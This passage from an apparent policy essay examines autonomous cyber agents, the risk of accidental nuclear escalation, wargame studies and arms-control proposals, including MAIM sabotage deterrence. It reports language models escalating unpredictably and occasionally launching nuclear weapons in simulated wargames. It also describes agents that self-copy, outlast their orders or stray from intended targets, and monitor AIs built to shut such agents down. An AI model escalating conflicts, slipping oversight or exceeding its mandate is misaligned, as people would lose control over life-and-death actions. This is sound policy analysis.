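The record of hacking without escalation also comes mostly from calm periods. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that hacking has worked as a pressure-release valve since the end of the Cold War because it gave leaders options that did not kill anyone. It also argues that other features of hacking become destabilising in an acute crisis, and that the change could be rapid. If so, the past thirty years are weak evidence of what hacking would do when two nuclear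 powers expect to fight.

### When an attack touches nuclear systems

The Lonergans make one exception to their reassuring account. They think cyber operations might trigger inadvertent escalation if they threaten nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems a state uses to warn of attack and direct its nuclear forces. Such escalation could also cause a disaster large enough to count as global. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths within a few years across several regions. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to reach that threshold soon, but that AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons has much more potential to do so.

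The HACCA report similarly predicts that highly autonomous agents would change little about deliberate escalation, since governments would have the same reasons as before to avoid a war. It treats accidents as the greater concern, and compares three routes from a cyberattack to a nuclear crisis.

Autonomous agents could make an attack on civilian systems such as banks or hospitals more severe, but states would probably have time to de-escalate. An attack on ports or power grids could do as much harm as bombing, but according to the report, a state willing to launch one is probably ready for conventional war anyway. This assumes that the state meant to hit that target, which would not hold if an agent chose the target itself.

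The remaining route is an attack on conventional military systems that are entangled with NC3, for instance because the same satellites and networks serve both. A state that meant only to disrupt an enemy's conventional forces might accidentally blind the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy could take this as the start of a first strike and feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them, with little time to find out what had happened. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and within that time Washington would have to detect the launch, judge what it meant and decide whether to respond.

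The report gives two reasons why autonomous agents would raise this risk. They would make attacks on military systems cheaper, so states would carry out more of them, and people understand less about how these agents fail than about how ordinary malware fails. States that know little about a rival's nuclear networks would be more likely to hit one by mistake.

A made-up example shows how the two reasons combine. Suppose each operation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of touching a system linked to nuclear forces. A state that runs 100 operations a year then has about a 1% chance of touching at least one such system that year. With 1,000 operations, the chance rises to about 9.5%. If unfamiliar failures also doubled the risk per operation, it would be about 18%. Better agents could cancel out these increases. If they cut the original risk per operation to 1 in 100,000, the chance with 1,000 operations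 would be about 1% again.

The calculation assumes that every operation carries the same risk and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is realistic. States would probably run more operations against military networks during a crisis, when contact is most dangerous. Copies of the same agent would also have the same blind spots, so their mistakes would tend to happen together. For the same average risk, there would be more years with no contact, but a bad year could bring many contacts at once, which would look much more like a planned attack.

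For contact to lead to war, the other state also has to notice the intrusion, misread it and act before anyone explains it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if one contact in a hundred led to a nuclear crisis, 1,000 operations a year would bring a yearly risk of about 0.1%.

Current US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems have some protection because they are old. Senior US commanders have called the cyber threat to them "fairly minimal", as legacy equipment has few connections an intruder could use. Even so, the HACCA report mentions a firewall problem in the 1990s that could have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Modernisation will also add connections. Some intrusions would be deliberate. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that states have reasons to break into a rival's NC3, to gather intelligence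 in peacetime and to disable its nuclear forces in war, though gaining remote access is difficult.

### What wargames show

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on how people might behave. It reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons, one learned that the rival had such a weapon against them, one was in both situations, and one was in neither. All the teams then faced a crisis, and most went on to a worse one in which the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

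No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis, and 9% did in the worse one. Every team that used them had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21% of those without the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those with it. Having the cyber weapon seems to have made players overconfident. Vulnerability on its own mostly made players cautious, whereas the theory that fear drives escalation would predict that vulnerable teams were the most dangerous. In the worse crisis, more than 80% of the teams that had the cyber weapon used it, and about 30% of the teams without it still included it in their plans. Many players thought of it as a less escalatory option.

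Some teams that feared losing control of their nuclear forces gave launch authority to lower commanders or planned to automate it. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), even a non-nuclear one. In a real crisis, an order like that would make retaliation automatic, so a cyber agent that strayed into the wrong network could set off a flash war.

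The researchers deliberately tested a worst case by describing a cyber weapon far more effective than a state is likely to have. The percentages also come from small groups, averaging fewer than 30 teams each. The teams had no live opponent, so the game can only show what people might do first, not whether two sides would keep escalating.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes wargames in which eight copies of a language model each governed an invented country. Each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

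Using newer models would not make such games much better evidence about automated cyber operations. A model playing a head of state picks from a list of actions and may treat the scenario as fiction, whereas a cyber agent moves through a network and does not control missiles. A closer test would put two cyber agents on linked test networks, give each a rule for retaliating, plant a false alarm and observe whether the exchange escalated or stopped.

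## Where arms-control scholars disagree, and what each side proposes

Arms-control scholars share many of these worries about escalation. They disagree with AI safety researchers mainly about which danger is most pressing, and so about what governments should do first.

In *When AI Agents Attack* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2026), Csernatoni and Pawlak start from law and the conduct of states, and ask whether Europe's rules are adequate for hacking agents. The laws of war require armed forces to attack only military targets, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The European Union holds that these rules cover cyber operations in an armed conflict. An agent that picks its own targets makes these rules harder to enforce. The state that launched it is still responsible, but other governments would struggle to prove what that state had ordered.

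The table compares the two groups, using a work that represents each position.

| | AI safety researchers | Arms-control scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Harm they fear most | The 2023 overview: extinction or a permanent loss of human control | Csernatoni and Pawlak: escalation, civilian harm and breaches of law |
| Evidence they trust | The HACCA report: trends in what AI systems can do | The Lonergans: how states have behaved after past cyberattacks |
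| Cause they stress | Dubber and Lazar: agents that copy themselves and outlast their orders | Csernatoni and Pawlak: policies that make offensive hacking routine |
| Remedy | Hendrycks and colleagues: the threat of sabotage against dangerous AI projects | Csernatoni and Pawlak: legal limits and political approval |

AISI's results show what an agent could do, while the record of past cyberattacks shows what governments have chosen to do. A scholar who trusts that record can therefore accept every AISI result and still doubt that a war will follow.

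The Carnegie Endowment paper focuses on US government policy as a cause of the danger. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes AI agents for defending networks and disrupting attackers, and Csernatoni and Pawlak read it as a sign that the government increasingly regards offensive hacking as a normal tool. They also worry that contractors might be among the first to use offensive agents, which would make a state's actions harder to distinguish from a company's. Better policy would reduce these dangers even if the agents stayed the same, but it would do much less about an agent that ignored its orders, which is what worries Dubber and Lazar.

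Some authors belong to both groups. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke ask a safety researcher's question about global catastrophe and answer it largely from the study of nuclear weapons. The HACCA report relies on the laws of war and United Nations norms, and its warning about unintended crises cites *Before It's Too Late* (2025), an essay by Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe loss of control as a distinct risk and think failures among interacting agents could turn a tool into something close to an independent attacker.

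Each group is also divided. Among safety researchers, David Krueger's organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium in *Superintelligence Strategy* because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. Among arms-control scholars, Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to push for international limits on autonomous cyberweapons, while a 2018 article by Burgers and Robinson, which Dubber and Lazar cite, is titled *Keep Dreaming: Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Viable Policy Option*.

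### Why a ban would be hard to verify

Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them, and the missiles still work afterwards. But many cyberweapons depend on a flaw that the target's owner doesn't know about. If a state showed such a weapon to inspectors, the owner could learn of the flaw and fix it, making the weapon useless. A state could also delete a weapon in front of witnesses and keep a copy elsewhere. Copies can leak, too, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools built by the NSA, which criminals soon used.

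Revealing a cyber agent would do less damage to it than revealing an ordinary cyberweapon would, because an agent that can find new flaws stays useful after an old one is fixed. But finding such a model would not prove a breach, since a model that attacks networks can also defend them. Dubber and Lazar add that someone could rebuild a military agent from its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) alone. Inspectors would have to check how a state uses its models, which is much harder than checking whether it has them.

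Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI could do some of this checking. An AI inspector would read the code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the project obeyed the rules, so nobody would have to reveal secrets to a foreign official. They call the idea speculative and propose it for monitoring AI development, not hacking. The inspector also couldn't check data centres that a state had hidden.

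Dubber and Lazar conclude that governments should try to contain military agents instead of banning them. Many governments would be reluctant to give up cyberweapons, which are cheap and deniable and give small states unusual leverage. A ban would not stop criminals or rogue states, and it might make defenders complacent. But Dubber and Lazar expect states rather than criminals to build the most dangerous agents, so a ban that bound only the major powers could still remove much of the danger. The difficulty of verification is a stronger argument against a ban, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has nearly as much reason to automate as it had before.

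Their alternative has three parts. To slow the spread of these agents, governments would avoid leaking hacking tools or handing them to proxy groups, and researchers would think harder before publishing model weights. To fight an escaped agent, defenders would develop better ways to detect unusual behaviour, feed the agent corrupted data, and lure it into decoy systems. To limit the damage, operators of power and water systems would divide their networks into isolated sections and keep manual controls and paper records.

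Some early evidence suggests that decoys work. The HACCA report cites an experiment in which AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. Better agents may learn to recognise them, but manual controls would still help, including against human hackers. Containment also requires no trust between rivals. Its main weakness is that it does little to stop a government from launching a badly tested agent.

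### Limits short of a ban

The 2023 overview proposes human oversight of high-stakes military decisions, AI for cyberdefence, and international agreements, preferably ones that states can verify and enforce. The HACCA report, which also expects a ban to fail, is more specific about who should decide. It proposes that a president or minister authorise high-risk offensive operations after reading a written risk assessment, and that legislative committees oversee them, as they do covert action. If an agent is meant to destroy physical systems, a person would watch it throughout and be able to stop it at once.

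Constant supervision conflicts with secrecy. The HACCA report expects operators to have little contact with deployed agents, because messages could help defenders find them. It suggests that a second AI could travel with the agent, check it for tampering or strange behaviour, and destroy it if something went wrong. The monitor should shut the agent down when in doubt, even though some missions would then fail. This technology is immature, so for now the decision to launch matters more than any control after it.

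The HACCA report and the Carnegie Endowment paper propose almost the same protected targets. Both would keep autonomous agents away from hospitals, civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems, and both call for political approval and risk assessments. States are already expected to spare critical infrastructure under United Nations norms, but these are not binding. A promise not to target a hospital also doesn't protect it from an agent that strays from its intended targets. The HACCA report therefore raises the possibility that some agents are unlawful by nature, because if the risk of losing control is high enough, their operators cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians.

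The HACCA report also proposes that states consider strict liability for high-risk operations. A state would then be liable for the damage its agent did even if the state had taken every reasonable precaution. This would address one cause of the race described earlier, in which governments take risks because other countries bear much of the harm. But a victim would first have to identify the state responsible, and no court could easily force a major power to pay.

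Existing law leaves large gaps. The laws of war do not govern peacetime espionage, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn against relying on limits set by AI companies. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Anthropic's Claude. The company refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the defence department declared it a supply-chain risk. The dispute shows the pressure a government can put on a company that sets limits, although it was not about hacking.

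Confidence-building measures help rivals avoid misunderstandings, usually without limiting their weapons. Examples include hotlines and the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships at sea. Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

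Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) point out that confidence-building measures in cyberspace assume that a person intended whatever happened. That assumption can fail even in defence. An electricity network may have to cut off a hacked substation within milliseconds, before an official could approve it. United Nations talks on cyberspace have covered the responsibility of states but not automated defences. If such a system disrupted a neighbouring country, its government could use a hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the disruption. This would help only if the government already knew what its system had done and the neighbour had some reason to believe the explanation. Logs of the system's actions could provide proof, but if the system were an offensive agent, they would also reveal the operation.

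### Sabotage as a safeguard

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, presents state hacking as a safeguard as well as a danger. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' dangerous AI projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

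The argument is that if a state tries to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone else, its rivals have a reason to stop it. The state could lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and use it to dominate them. A government that expects its rivals to stop the project has a reason not to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to spy on and disrupt.

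Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, which might degrade a model while it trains. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same sites. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They advise states to avoid the higher rungs by expanding their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects.

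Stability would also require rivals to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a war. They would need inspections or other ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service, and controls on chip smuggling to stop reckless actors from running such projects. Data centres should be far from cities, and states should agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles.

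Nuclear deterrence threatens an attacker's cities, but under MAIM a state caught building superintelligence might lose only the project. Suppose a government values success at 10 and would lose 1 if the project were sabotaged. If *p* is the chance of sabotage, the project is worth attempting as long as 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, or until *p* reaches about 91%. If rivals detect 80% of such projects and stop 80% of those they detect, *p* is only 64%, and the loss from sabotage would have to exceed about 5.6 to deter the government. Rivals could increase that loss by threatening other targets, as the top of the ladder allows, but mistakes would then be more dangerous. Even if sabotage deterred no one, it might still delay superintelligence, which is part of what Hendrycks and colleagues want.

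Secrecy also weakens the threat behind MAIM, just as it makes a ban hard to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, yet they recommend some cyberattacks because they leave few signs. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so a government whose project is sabotaged may blame bad luck and not learn that its rival is willing to act. A state also can't easily prove that it is able to sabotage a project, because a demonstration would show the rival what to fix.

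Rivals must also find the project and judge it correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in a phone or workplace chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. These answers are reasonable while advanced AI needs enormous data centres, but they would be less convincing if a new algorithm let a small team make the same progress with fewer chips.

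An attack could be misread even if it hit the right target. The victim might not be able to tell whether sabotage of a power plant was meant to stop an AI project or prepare for an invasion. If the plant also served a town, the attack would harm the kind of civilian infrastructure that the HACCA report proposes protecting from autonomous agents. An escalation ladder that both sides understood would reduce the confusion. But Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a way to achieve stability without lengthy treaty negotiations, and it is hard to see how rivals could agree on inspections and unfortified data centres without negotiating.

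States might also protect their projects from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while insiders and hackers could still reach it. That is a good argument against expecting complete protection. Partial protection could be more dangerous, because if a state protected its projects from hackers but not from missiles, its rivals would have to choose between a physical attack and doing nothing. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends better security for model weights to keep them from terrorists, and some of the same measures would make sabotage harder.

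People could approve every act of sabotage under MAIM, because it does not require software to attack by itself. But it would give governments a new reason to build large stocks of cyberweapons, and governments that feared missing a rival's breakthrough would have a reason to automate the attacks.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have started on some of the more modest measures. During Xi Jinping's September visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported the channel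 and faster work on military communications. Xinhua's list does not define an AI incident, so it's unclear whether either country would have to report a hacking agent that had strayed.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they disagreed about international AI rules. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding between them that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

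No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's wording would not restrict most state hacking. Governments seldom call espionage a major military operation, and a person who gives an agent its goal is involved in some sense, even if the agent then works alone for weeks. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected would have met this standard, since people approved its main steps. Bessent also told CNBC that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the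 G20 summit in Miami.
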